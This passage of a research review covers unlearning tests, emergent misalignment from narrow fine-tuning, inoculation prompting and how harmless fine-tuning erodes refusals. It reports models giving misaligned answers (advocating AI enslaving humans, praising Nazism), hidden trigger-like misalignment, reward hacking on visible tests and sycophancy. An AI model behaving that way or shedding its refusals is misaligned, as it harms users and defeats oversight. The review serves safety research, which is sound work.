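Training on the targets alone also weakened many paths, even though the supporting facts weren't in the forget set. This spillover counts as success in the score. The amount of spillover depends on how training changes the weights. With gradient ascent on Qwen, forgetting only the targets scored 0.799 under full fine-tuning but 0.109 with a LoRA adapter. The method also became less effective as the number of targets grew. Averaged over five unlearning methods, the score on Qwen fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, perhaps because the search missed more of the paths.

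The score measures the model's confidence in the supporting facts, not whether it can still deduce the target. Blocking the paths to that deduction also goes beyond strict unlearning. If the books' statements about the Weasley parents stay in the training data, a retrained model could work out that Ron and Ginny are siblings, so an unlearned model that does the same still meets the strict definition. For hazardous knowledge, a developer may well want to prevent the inference anyway, even though this also removes some harmless facts.

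### Checking which weights changed

All these tests look for knowledge from the outside, because nobody knows exactly where an ordinary model stores a fact. For *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models in which they knew where specific facts were stored. They continued training two OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group could update only that group's weights, while ordinary text could update all of them. The models were meant to forget the people in three groups and retain those in the other three.

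An unlearning method should then change mainly the weights that hold the forget groups. To test this, the researchers scored every weight by how much, or in which direction, unlearning had changed it. Localization precision is the probability that a random weight from the region holding the forget groups scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere. A perfect method would reach 1, and one that changed weights indiscriminately would get 0.5.

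On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored only 0.515. SimNPO is a version of negative preference optimization that needs no reference model. It suppressed the addresses almost completely, so good behavior on the forget set did not show whether it had changed the right weights. Two methods that try to locate knowledge before editing it did no better. For comparison, the researchers restricted a simple method, Gradient Difference, to the weights where the addresses were actually stored. It scored 0.915, and the model forgot the target addresses while retaining the ones it was meant to keep.

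They then retrained each model to answer questions about other people and prompted it 200 times about each of the 100 people it was meant to forget. Models trained with the two locating methods leaked many of the email addresses, those trained with SimNPO leaked some, and those trained with the method given the true location leaked the fewest. But for phone numbers and driver's license numbers, SimNPO resisted leakage as well as the method given the true location, so precision and resistance were not consistently linked.

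The setup also favors precise editing, because the researchers put the knowledge in a small set of weights. In an ordinary model, the knowledge may be spread too widely for any small set of weights to contain it. The forget and retain sets always covered different kinds of information, such as email addresses and birth cities, because some methods did badly when both sets covered the same kind. Real requests will often require a model to forget some information while retaining other information of the same kind.

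### What would count as removal

To show that knowledge has been removed, researchers have to compare the unlearned model with a reference model that never saw the forget set. The unlearned model should relearn the material no faster than the reference, reveal no more of it after quantization, and infer no more of it from the facts that remain. Yoon and colleagues add that the unlearned model should not keep broader abilities the reference lacks. For example, a test for the misused math data would use new math problems instead of the original ones.

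Poisoned data is a demanding test of unlearning because it is meant to change the model's behavior, not to be memorized. Yoon and colleagues cite a study in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the behavior that poisoned examples had caused, even though the forget set contained all of those examples and nothing else.

No method applied to a large language model after training has yet been shown to meet this standard while preserving the model's other abilities. The most promising results are incomplete. The apparently irreversible case in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* was tested only against relearning without forget-set examples, Scholten and colleagues did not test relearning, and the precise edits in *LACUNA* needed a map of the weights that ordinary models don't have. Filtering the data, confining knowledge to chosen weights during training and distilling into a fresh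 network avoid some of these problems but require control over training.

Whether suppression is enough depends on who can change the weights. If a company offers a model only through its own service and doesn't let customers fine-tune it, outsiders can't run a relearning attack, so good suppression may be enough. If the company publishes the weights, anyone with a few relevant documents can try to retrain the model to recover the knowledge.

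## How narrow fine-tuning changes general behavior

A company that trains a model on the company's own legal answers wants to change only how the model answers legal questions. If those answers are subtly harmful, the model may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects too, which is called emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment is an unusually clear case of spillover because experimenters know exactly what they taught the model and can measure how far the change went beyond it.

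### The insecure-code experiment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, none of which mentioned security. Each answer was code with a security flaw and no comment or warning. On new coding requests, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

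The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored each answer for harm and coherence, and the researchers left out the incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original gave none. Some answers called for AI to enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology or gave illegal advice. The rate was about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models. The researchers selected the questions, so these rates don't estimate how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

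Three comparison models did not become broadly misaligned. One learned from secure code, and another learned to comply with harmful requests, which the insecure-code model mostly still refused. The third learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its training data asked for the flaws for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. The researchers concluded that the effect depends on the intent the answers seem to imply as well as their content.

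Even fine-tuning on lists of numbers can cause misalignment. The researchers told a model to be evil and had it continue nearly 15,000 number sequences, which it often did with numbers such as 666 and 911. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the completed sequences, leaving out the instruction to be evil. The resulting model gave misaligned answers mainly when a question had the same format as the training prompts. The models fine-tuned on insecure code also gave more misaligned answers when they had to answer in Python strings.

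### Why the examples allow a broad lesson

The training examples show the model only how to answer coding requests. "Do harm when asked for code" and "do harm always" therefore have the same training loss.

A model with two adjustable weights shows what training does with this freedom. Suppose the log-odds of a harmful answer are

log-odds = −6 + a + b × c

where c is 1 for coding requests and 0 for all others. The weight a is a general tendency to do harm, and b is a tendency that applies only to code. Both start at zero, so the model gives harmful answers 0.25% of the time. Training then raises the log-odds on coding requests to 2, which makes 88% of those answers harmful. This requires a + b = 8, but the examples give no reason to prefer one split over another. Since c is always 1 in the training data, a and b receive the same gradient and both end at 4. The log-odds on other requests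 are now −2, so the model gives harmful answers to 12% of them.

The even split is also the smallest change that fits the data. It moves the weights a distance of √(4² + 4²), or 5.7, while putting the whole change in b would move them by 8. If the general weight had twice as much effect on the answer, training would rely on it more, and 60% of the answers to other requests would be harmful. Real networks may have a similar bias. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 finding that the general solution is more stable than the narrow one and takes a smaller weight change.

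Stopping training early does not seem to help. Betley and colleagues trained copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on either secure or insecure code and tested them every ten steps. The two groups began to differ in their coding first, and in broad misalignment after about 40 steps. But performance on the coding task kept improving after that, so a developer who stopped at step 40 would have a model that had not fully learned the task.

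In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether a different learning-rate schedule would lead to a narrower solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, with learning rates that fell smoothly, restarted or cycled up and down. They looked for pairs of runs in which the run that had learned the advice better was also better aligned in general. The largest alignment gap in such a pair was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on 24 test questions. It shrank to about 4 points on 200 everyday questions and about 2 on 320 questions about harmful behavior, so most of it was probably noise. Across the runs, lower training loss generally went with more misalignment. The experiment covered only one model and one dataset, but it gave no sign that changing the schedule alone makes a narrow solution easy to reach.

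### Five ways to keep the lesson narrow

Kaczér and colleagues compared defenses that a company could use when it lets customers fine-tune its models. The company may not know whether a customer's data is harmful, so the defense has to prevent broad misalignment without blocking what the customer wants to teach. The researchers tested five approaches:

- a KL penalty toward the original model
- a penalty on changes in the model's internal activations
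- steering with a "persona vector" for evil during training
- mixing in harmless examples
- inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training to behave badly

They computed both penalties on the customer's examples instead of a separate retain set. The penalties therefore discourage the model from learning what those examples teach, as well as from generalizing it to other contexts.

A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it has instructions to be evil and when it has instructions to be helpful. During training, the researchers add this vector e to the activations h at one layer:

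h′ = h + α × e

The vector already pushes the model toward harmful answers, so training needs to change the weights less in that direction. The researchers remove the vector after training. In the two-weight example, adding the vector is like raising the log-odds without changing either weight, so both a and b need to change less. Because this includes b, the method may weaken the narrow lesson too.

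For the mixed-in data, the researchers compared random examples from a general collection with examples they selected using the score

score = (L_mis − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

L_aligned is the original model's average loss per token on the example's answer, and L_mis is the average for several deliberately misaligned models. The small constant ε keeps very low losses from dominating. An answer with an L_aligned of 0.5 and an L_mis of 0.9 scores about 0.8, while one with losses of 1.5 and 1.6 scores 0.07. A high score means that the misaligned models assign the answer a much lower probability than the original model does, so training on it should counteract misalignment. None of the misaligned models had trained on the dataset under test. The researchers also removed refusals, which had high scores but made the final models less coherent.

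The four harmful datasets contained insecure code and subtly bad legal, medical and security advice, with 5,400 training examples each. The table shows results, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on the medical data. The first two columns cover general questions. The third shows how often the model gave harmful answers to new medical questions, so a high number means it learned to give bad medical advice.

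| | Misaligned, general | Incoherent, general | Harmful, medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 19.75 | 11.21 | 51.73 |
| KL penalty | 1.58 | 0.54 | 35.77 |
| Activation penalty | 20.21 | 11.08 | 51.27 |
| Persona vector | 0.17 | 1.88 | 29.67 |
| Inoculation prompting | 9.75 | 4.75 | 52.47 |
| 5% random harmless data | 4.42 | 13.33 | 52.00 |
| 5% selected harmless data | 1.48 | 10.62 | 52.35 |

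The persona vector prevented the most general misalignment, but it also kept the model from learning much of the medical lesson. Selected data prevented nearly as much general misalignment and left the medical lesson intact. The activation penalty had almost no effect at any strength the researchers tried.

The effect of the KL penalty depended heavily on its strength, λ. On the medical data, the model kept the trained behavior at λ = 0.03, but 10.25% of its general answers were still misaligned. λ = 0.1 gave the results in the table. At λ = 0.3, general misalignment disappeared, but so did most of the trained behavior, and only 6.6% of medical answers were harmful. On insecure code, however, λ = 0.03 cut general misalignment from 4.01% to 0.54% and barely affected the trained behavior. A developer therefore can't choose one strength in advance for every dataset.

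Increasing the share of selected data was safer. Adding selected data equal to 50% of the dataset's size cut general misalignment on the medical data to 0.08%, while 51.1% of medical answers stayed harmful. The same share of random data also reduced general misalignment, but it made 29.6% of general answers incoherent.

The researchers then tested harmless tasks. In one, the model had to solve arithmetic problems whose operators had new meanings, so that "4 + 2" might equal 8. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from about zero to between 30% and 38%. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1% on every version with changed operators. The original model gives the new answers almost no probability, so the penalty for learning them is large. The other defenses did not prevent the model from learning this task.

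On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, however, the KL penalty raised accuracy slightly, from 41.6% to 44.6%, and the persona vector raised it to 48.8%. The penalty may therefore be a problem mainly for tasks that contradict what the model already knows.

Reinforcement learning on math problems raised a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66% to 91% when no defense was used. Accuracy fell to 38% with the persona vector at the strength that had worked best on the harmful datasets. Neither mixing in harmless data nor inoculation prompting caused this problem.

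Most of these scores come from single runs, although the math results average three. The paper lists both 2.21% and 2.96% for the same KL setting on legal data, so small differences between methods mean little. Selecting data also helped less consistently in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Selected data did better than random data on medical advice (7.9% general misalignment compared with 11.3%), but slightly worse on legal and security advice.

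### Mixed-in data and hidden misalignment

Researchers disagree about whether mixing in harmless data prevents emergent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* investigated the disagreement in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Much of it came from the length of the test prompts, since lengthening the short standard questions substantially changed the measured misalignment. No single property of the mixed-in data explained the disagreement. The paper also found a region of the model's activations that predicts whether a set of harmless data will prevent misalignment. Rewriting the data to fall inside that region reduced misalignment in both models.

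The content of the test prompt also affects how often misalignment appears. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, the rate was 25.0%. With the same system prompt and only 20% insecure code in the training data, the rate was still 22.3%. The harmless data had taught the model to behave well in ordinary conversation, but this did not carry over to contexts that resembled the harmful examples.

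A model can also learn a cue based on meaning. In another experiment, 20% of the training data consisted of fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. This resembles a backdoor that nobody planted deliberately, and ordinary tests would miss it because they don't include the cue.

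*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) explains this as another pattern the model could learn because the examples don't rule it out. A prompt has a context, such as a user's security problem, and a request. Both concern the fine-tuning subject in the harmful examples, and neither does in the mixed-in examples. The model can therefore avoid general misalignment but still learn to give harmful answers when the context concerns that subject, even if the request doesn't.

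An extension of the two-weight example shows this. Harmless examples keep the general weight a near zero, and separate weights for the context and the request replace b. The harmful examples again determine only the sum of these two weights, so each may end at 4. When an unrelated request follows a security context, the log-odds of a harmful answer are then −2, so 12% of the answers are harmful.

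Mai and Kaczér's remedy is to add training examples that pair the context found in the fine-tuning data with a good answer. They take a sentence about the user's situation from that data, put it before or after a harmless request, and keep the request's original answer. In one example, a user worries about security alerts and then asks for a cartoon character's Instagram account. The method requires no labels, no second model and no knowledge of whether the fine-tuning data is harmful.

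The tests used Qwen2.5-7B, with three runs per setting. All the defenses added harmless data equal to 20% of the fine-tuning set. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions when a sentence about the fine-tuning subject preceded the question.

| | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 63.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Harmless data | 18.9 | 41.9 | 58.2 |
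| Half of it, repeated without added sentences | 22.1 | 39.8 | 59.1 |
| Half of it, repeated with everyday sentences | 6.0 | 15.3 | 22.3 |
| Half of it, repeated with sentences from the fine-tuning data | 2.6 | 6.1 | 12.8 |

Without the opening sentence, ordinary harmless data had seemed to work, with misalignment between 1.9% and 5.6%. Longer prompts alone can't explain most of the difference, because when the added sentence was about an everyday subject, misalignment was only 1.1% for the security model and 1.7% for the legal model, though it reached 11.7% for the medical model.

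The model still learned the narrow lesson despite the new examples, since at least 92.9% of its answers to questions within each subject remained harmful. Much of the remaining misalignment was close to that lesson. In 74% to 90% of the remaining misaligned answers, the model ignored the general question and gave bad advice about the problem mentioned before it. Everyday sentences provided most of the benefit, so the model seems to have learned partly that a description of someone's situation doesn't call for a harmful answer. The method can't protect against cues that never appear in the fine-tuning prompts, such as an unusual output format.

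### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behavior, fine-tunes on the original answers, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Two groups published the method in October 2025.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was to capitalize instead, the model later answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

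Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole. This fits the softmax gradient, which pushes a token up less as the token becomes more likely. If the model starts an answer in Spanish 1% of the time, the push toward a Spanish opening is 0.99, and it falls to 0.05 if the instruction raises that probability to 95%. Capital letters are still unlikely, so the model continues to learn them.

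Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after this training. The meaning of an instruction therefore matters, not just the presence of extra text.

To reduce emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It greatly reduced broad misalignment in models fine-tuned on insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, or answers expressing odd tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behavior in each case, perhaps because the instruction described general malice rather than the specific task. A similar instruction that mentioned writing code but not its flaws did not reduce the misalignment.

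The method can also weaken a backdoor while a model is learning it. The researchers trained a model on a mix of insecure code, used when the prompt contained a trigger, and secure code, used when it did not. Telling the model during training that it was evil only when the prompt contained "an unusual token" prevented most of the triggered misalignment. The developer needed to suspect that there was a trigger, but didn't need to know what it was or which examples contained it.

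*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on four other problems: code that passes only the visible tests, reliance on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews, agreement with users' wrong answers, and toxic replies. Instructions that brought out the bad behavior more strongly before training generally gave better protection, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90, so developers can choose an instruction by testing candidates before training. This way of choosing failed for a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Small changes in wording could also matter a great deal. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

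Results also vary between models. In Kaczér and colleagues' comparison, inoculation cut general misalignment on the medical data by only about half in the smaller Qwen model. In the larger model, it cut general misalignment from 35.4% to 5.8%, but harmful answers to medical questions also fell, from 64.3% to 44.6%.

The main weakness of inoculation is that the instruction can become a trigger for misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code and found that it behaved well without a system prompt but became misaligned under several harmless system prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code reacted this way.

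A more extreme case involved training data whose answers matched details of Hitler's life. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question had the same format as that data. Most models trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never gave that name without a system prompt, but gave it nearly every time when the instruction was present. Even telling them never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the behavior back. A different inoculation instruction caused a much narrower reaction, so the size of this problem is hard to predict.

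In one experiment, training a model on its own false answers caused less misalignment than training it on another model's. Researchers had GPT-4.1 write obviously false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation instruction, then trained it on them. With the exact instruction present, 11.6% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's false answers. Similar instructions had no effect on the model trained on its own answers. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that mixing in examples of a model reporting on itself also reduced the spread of misalignment from the inoculation instruction to related ones.

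These results also weaken one of the original comparisons in the insecure-code experiment. Tan and colleagues argue that asking for insecure code for a class works as a kind of inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues retested models trained on such requests, using questions that also mentioned preparing a class. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but GPT-4o only 0.3%. A legitimate reason for the code may therefore confine the misalignment to similar contexts instead of preventing it.

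### What spreads, and where

The most common explanation is that narrow training strengthens a character trait. A language model has learned to imitate many kinds of people, and a malicious or careless assistant would write insecure code without a warning. If training on such code makes the model more like that character, its answers to unrelated questions change too. Adding the persona vector for evil during training prevents much of this broad effect, which supports the explanation.

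In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues report more direct evidence that the effect of training on insecure code depends on whose behavior the code seems to show. They took a model with no safety training and fine-tuned it on insecure code, varying only whether the code's writer was labeled as the "Assistant" or as a second user. The model gave misaligned answers 58.2% of the time with the "Assistant" label and 5.6% with the second-user label. With secure code, the rates were 2.6% and 1.6%.

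A second explanation is that fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training, so the model returns to how it behaved before that training. Some results fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers written by people online and found that even the highest-rated answers caused some broad misalignment, though the lowest-rated ones caused more. The fine-tuned models also tended to do worst on questions that the original pretrained model did badly on, but the correlation was only about 0.3.

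Erosion can't be the whole explanation, because models without safety training also become misaligned. In the Nature paper, they became misaligned more often than models with safety training, although the difference is uncertain because some answers contained insecure code as well as misaligned statements. Erosion also doesn't explain why the insecure-code model kept refusing harmful requests.

Neither explanation predicts which questions will bring out the misalignment. To study this, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing). They fine-tuned each model on harmful answers from one combination and tested it on all twelve. Misalignment spread more readily to other subjects than to other tasks, so a model trained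 to give bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a misleading medical summary.

Part of this pattern may come from the test questions, since a request for advice leaves more room for a harmful answer than a request for a summary. Prompts that another model rated as leaving more room did produce more misalignment. To control for this, Askin and colleagues trained a small model on artificial sequences in which every task had two equally valid answer rules, then taught it to switch rules on one combination of task and subject. The switch again spread more to other subjects than to other tasks. It also spread further when the model had learned the task well before the switch, perhaps because it then used the same internal steps for every subject.

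Zhang and colleagues found a related pattern inside language models. The more a test prompt's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts, the more similarly fine-tuning tended to change their representations. This relationship was strong in a middle layer but much weaker in the last one, and it concerned only the representations, not the harmfulness of the answers.

The character explanation and the data explanation are compatible. A character trait currently best explains why one kind of harm leads to others, while similarity to the training data helps determine where they appear. Erosion probably adds a smaller effect. A general safety test is therefore not enough after narrow fine-tuning. Developers also need to test the model with questions that share the task, context and format of the training data but don't ask for the behavior it taught.

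## Why later training undoes suppression

A suppressed behavior can return even when the later training data has nothing to do with it. Researchers have studied this most closely in models trained to refuse harmful requests, which can start answering them again after further training on harmless examples. Researchers agree that this happens but disagree about why.

### A hundred harmless examples

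Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used each model as released and trained two copies of it to refuse more reliably, one on 256 safety examples and one on about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. After this training, neither copy gave any unsafe answers on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests. They then fine-tuned every version on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers and the accuracy on a general exam before and after this fine-tuning.

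| | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, after | Exam, before | Exam, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 68.6 | 55.0 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0.0 | 85.7 | 66.5 | 52.5 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0.0 | 59.6 | 63.1 | 47.2 |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 74.3 | 69.7 |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0.0 | 72.4 | 74.0 | 70.9 |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0.0 | 67.5 | 73.7 | 68.7 |

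Training on a second set of harmless instructions had similar effects. The same training also raised the rate of unsafe answers from zero to 67% in a Llama model that had learned to refuse through DPO.

To compare refusals with another recently learned ability, the researchers trained separate copies of the models on science questions and then on the same 100 harmless examples. Science accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4% on Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% on Qwen, an average relative drop of about 10%. Refusals were much more fragile than science knowledge, but the difference is less clear on Llama because its exam accuracy also fell by 14 to 16 points.

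### Signs that the ability to refuse survives

Guo and colleagues then measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. They gave the model 100 harmful prompts and calculated the gradient g of the log-probability of each refusal. For each weight matrix, they estimated the Fisher information as the average of g × gᵀ. Its largest eigenvalue, which they call the sharpness, shows how strongly refusals respond to a small weight change in the most sensitive direction.

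In the original Llama model, sensitivity was more concentrated for refusals than for science questions, with the leading direction accounting for 49% of the total over the 64 largest eigenvalues for refusals and 27% for science. Safety training then lowered the sharpness for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. Harmless fine-tuning made the middle layers flatter still but raised the sharpness again near the output. In one weight matrix of the final layer, it rose by a factor of 11.2 for refusals and 1.2 for science. Guo and colleagues conclude that refusals depend on a narrow route from the model's internal recognition of harm to its output, and that harmless training disrupts this route.

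The sharpness measurement leaves cause and effect unclear. The gradient of a log-probability shrinks as the probability nears one, and the 100 prompts came from the safety training data, which had just taught the model to refuse them. With only two possible tokens, the sharpness estimate is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the refusal token. It would rise about elevenfold if p fell from 99% to 96.7%, even if nothing else in the network changed. Part of the increase may therefore reflect that refusals had become less likely, though this wouldn't explain why the increase occurred only near the output.

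The researchers also looked for a refusal signal inside the model. At each layer, they used the activations to score words that begin a refusal and words that begin a compliant answer. After harmless training, the refusal score still rose through the layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. Replacing the final layer's activations with those of the safety-trained model restored 96.9% of the original gap between the two scores. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network does very little after its final layer, so the replacement nearly determines the final scores. Replacements in earlier layers had smaller effects, which is more informative because it suggests that the later layers had changed too.

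Refusals were also easy to restore. Beginning each answer with "I'm sorry" reduced unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama copy trained on 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the copy trained on 10,000. This fits the earlier finding that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Training on ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero in both model families. Fifty were enough even after training on 5,000 harmless examples. But pretrained models can also continue a refusal once it has started, so these results don't prove that the earlier safety training left a trace. Proving that would require a comparison with a model that never had such training.

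### How training could drift toward refusals

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, ask how training that starts out unrelated to refusals can harm them. In a model with n weights, a random update has on average only d/n of its squared length along any chosen set of d directions. For ten sensitive directions in a model with seven billion weights, that is about one part in 700 million, so random updates would almost never harm refusals.

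Real updates aren't random, and the paper describes three conditions under which they do harm:

- Refusals depend strongly on a few directions in the weights and hardly at all on the others.
- When fine-tuning begins, its gradient has almost no component along those directions.
- As the weights move, the gradient turns toward those directions.

The turning comes from the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. Let g be the gradient of that loss at the start and H the matrix of its second derivatives. After a short training time t, which is the number of steps times the learning rate, the weights have changed by approximately

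change in weights = −t × g + (t² / 2) × H × g

The first term causes almost no movement along the sensitive directions, so that movement comes mainly from the second term and grows as t². The safety-trained model starts at the point where refusals are best. The slope there is zero, so the harm to refusals depends on the curvature and grows as the square of the movement, or t⁴.

A model with two weights shows how this happens. Suppose a is an ordinary weight, b affects refusals, both start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is

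loss = −a − a × b

At the start, changing b doesn't affect the loss, so the first step changes only a. Once a has risen, raising b also lowers the loss, so training begins to raise b too. After a short training time t, a is about t and b is about t²/2. If the harm to refusals is 50 × b², it grows from 0.00125 at t = 0.1 to 0.02 at t = 0.2, so doubling the training time multiplies the harm by 16.

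For a real model, the paper derives a lower bound on the harm proportional to γ² × t⁴, where γ measures how strongly the curvature steers training into the sensitive directions and t is the training time. Early in training, doubling t multiplies this bound by 16. The actual harm can be larger and grow faster.

Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable", but this holds only under their assumptions. They assume that the safety-trained model gives exactly the intended probabilities on safety prompts, although an appendix replaces this with a weaker condition. They also assume smooth losses, extremely small steps and a short training time. Most importantly, they assume without proof that γ is above zero. If the sensitive directions rotate during training, the steering must also be strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

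The proof also has a gap. Its bound on the harm subtracts an error that can be as large as a constant times t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small (at t = 0.1, t³ is 0.001 and t⁴ is 0.0001). The two-weight example avoids this problem because its harm is exactly quadratic in b, but for real models the fourth-power law would need a tighter limit on the error. If the gradient overlaps even slightly with the sensitive directions at the start, it also causes movement proportional to t, which is larger than t² at first. The law could therefore describe only a limited stretch of early training.

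The experiments test only part of the theory. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion on seven datasets, and had another model score the harmfulness of their answers from 1 to 5. Sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions, as the theory requires. The researchers also calculated an overlap score, which measures how far each fine-tuned model had moved along those directions. When they trained all the weights, this score was generally higher for harmful datasets than for ordinary ones. One exception was a set of ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had selected for its damaging effect. It raised Llama's harmfulness score from 1.11 to 3.70, but its overlap score was not unusually high.

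With LoRA adapters, the overlap score had no clear relationship to harmfulness. Training on two harmless datasets also left Llama's harmfulness practically unchanged, at 1.10. The next section describes another case in which harmless training did not revive a suppressed behavior. The experiments did not measure whether the gradient turned or how the harm grew over time, so the central mechanism and the fourth-power law remain untested.

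### Elasticity

An older explanation starts from the amount of training data behind each behavior. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂(p) bits to store, so a model that predicts text better can compress it better.

Ji and colleagues consider a model that has to compress a huge pretraining dataset and a much smaller alignment dataset. A developer then adds a third, even smaller dataset. Under certain assumptions, they prove that compression worsens faster for the alignment data than for the pretraining data, by a factor of roughly the ratio of their sizes. If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times as large, compression of the alignment data worsens about 10,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer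 one stretches less, and call the tendency to return to pretraining behavior "elasticity".

The theorem describes a single model fitted to all three datasets together. In practice, developers train on them one after another, and a gradient step on new data does not depend directly on how much data came before. The theorem also assumes that the data follow a particular distribution. The evidence for elasticity is therefore mainly experimental.

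Ji and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews or safe answers, then trained them on the opposite. Models given more of the first training had better scores before the second, but their scores fell faster at first and then more slowly. The initial drop was also faster in larger Qwen models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of a small model pretrained on more data. But training on the opposite behavior also teaches that behavior, so these experiments can't separate a return to pretrained behavior from new learning.

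The amount of pretraining data may matter because it changes how sensitive the model is to further training, rather than because the model returns to the larger dataset. According to *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), models with longer pretraining are sharper, which makes them quicker to learn new things and to forget old ones.

### Later tests of elasticity

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on only harmless data moves a safety-trained model back toward its pretrained version. They sorted 15,000 instructions by the size of the gradient each produced in the safety-trained model, then compared training on different groups of 3,000. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, which gave unsafe answers 2.1% of the time before this training. The last two columns show how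 far, in KL divergence, the resulting model's outputs were from those of the pretrained and safety-trained models.

| Examples | Unsafe answers (%) | Distance from pretrained | Distance from safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradients | 18.4 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Random | 12.7 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Medium gradients | 5.8 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The most damaging examples also left the model closest to its pretrained version, and the same happened with a Llama model. This fits elasticity, but many kinds of change to the safety-trained model could also bring it closer to the pretrained one. So the researchers checked whether large gradients pointed from the safety-trained weights back toward the pretrained weights. They found only weak to moderate correlations (0.18 to 0.41) in the final layer and none in the middle layers.

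The damaging examples also tended to have short answers, such as a category label, unlike the long answers these models usually give. Some of the damage may come from learning a new answer format. Bach and colleagues found that limiting the size of each gradient did not protect the model well enough, so the kind of example seems to matter as well as the size of the update.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the return without referring to the size of the pretraining data. Each step of supervised fine-tuning lowers the scores of tokens the model would otherwise have produced, and the researchers call the effect of this on alignment the "rebound". In the simplest version of their theory, a change to a token's score in one context carries over only to the same token in other contexts. The rebound is then

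rebound = −P × (sum of a_i²) + (1 − P) × (sum of m_i²)

where P is the probability of an aligned answer. The a_i are the probabilities of different tokens given that the answer is aligned, and the m_i are the same for misaligned answers. A negative rebound makes aligned answers less likely.

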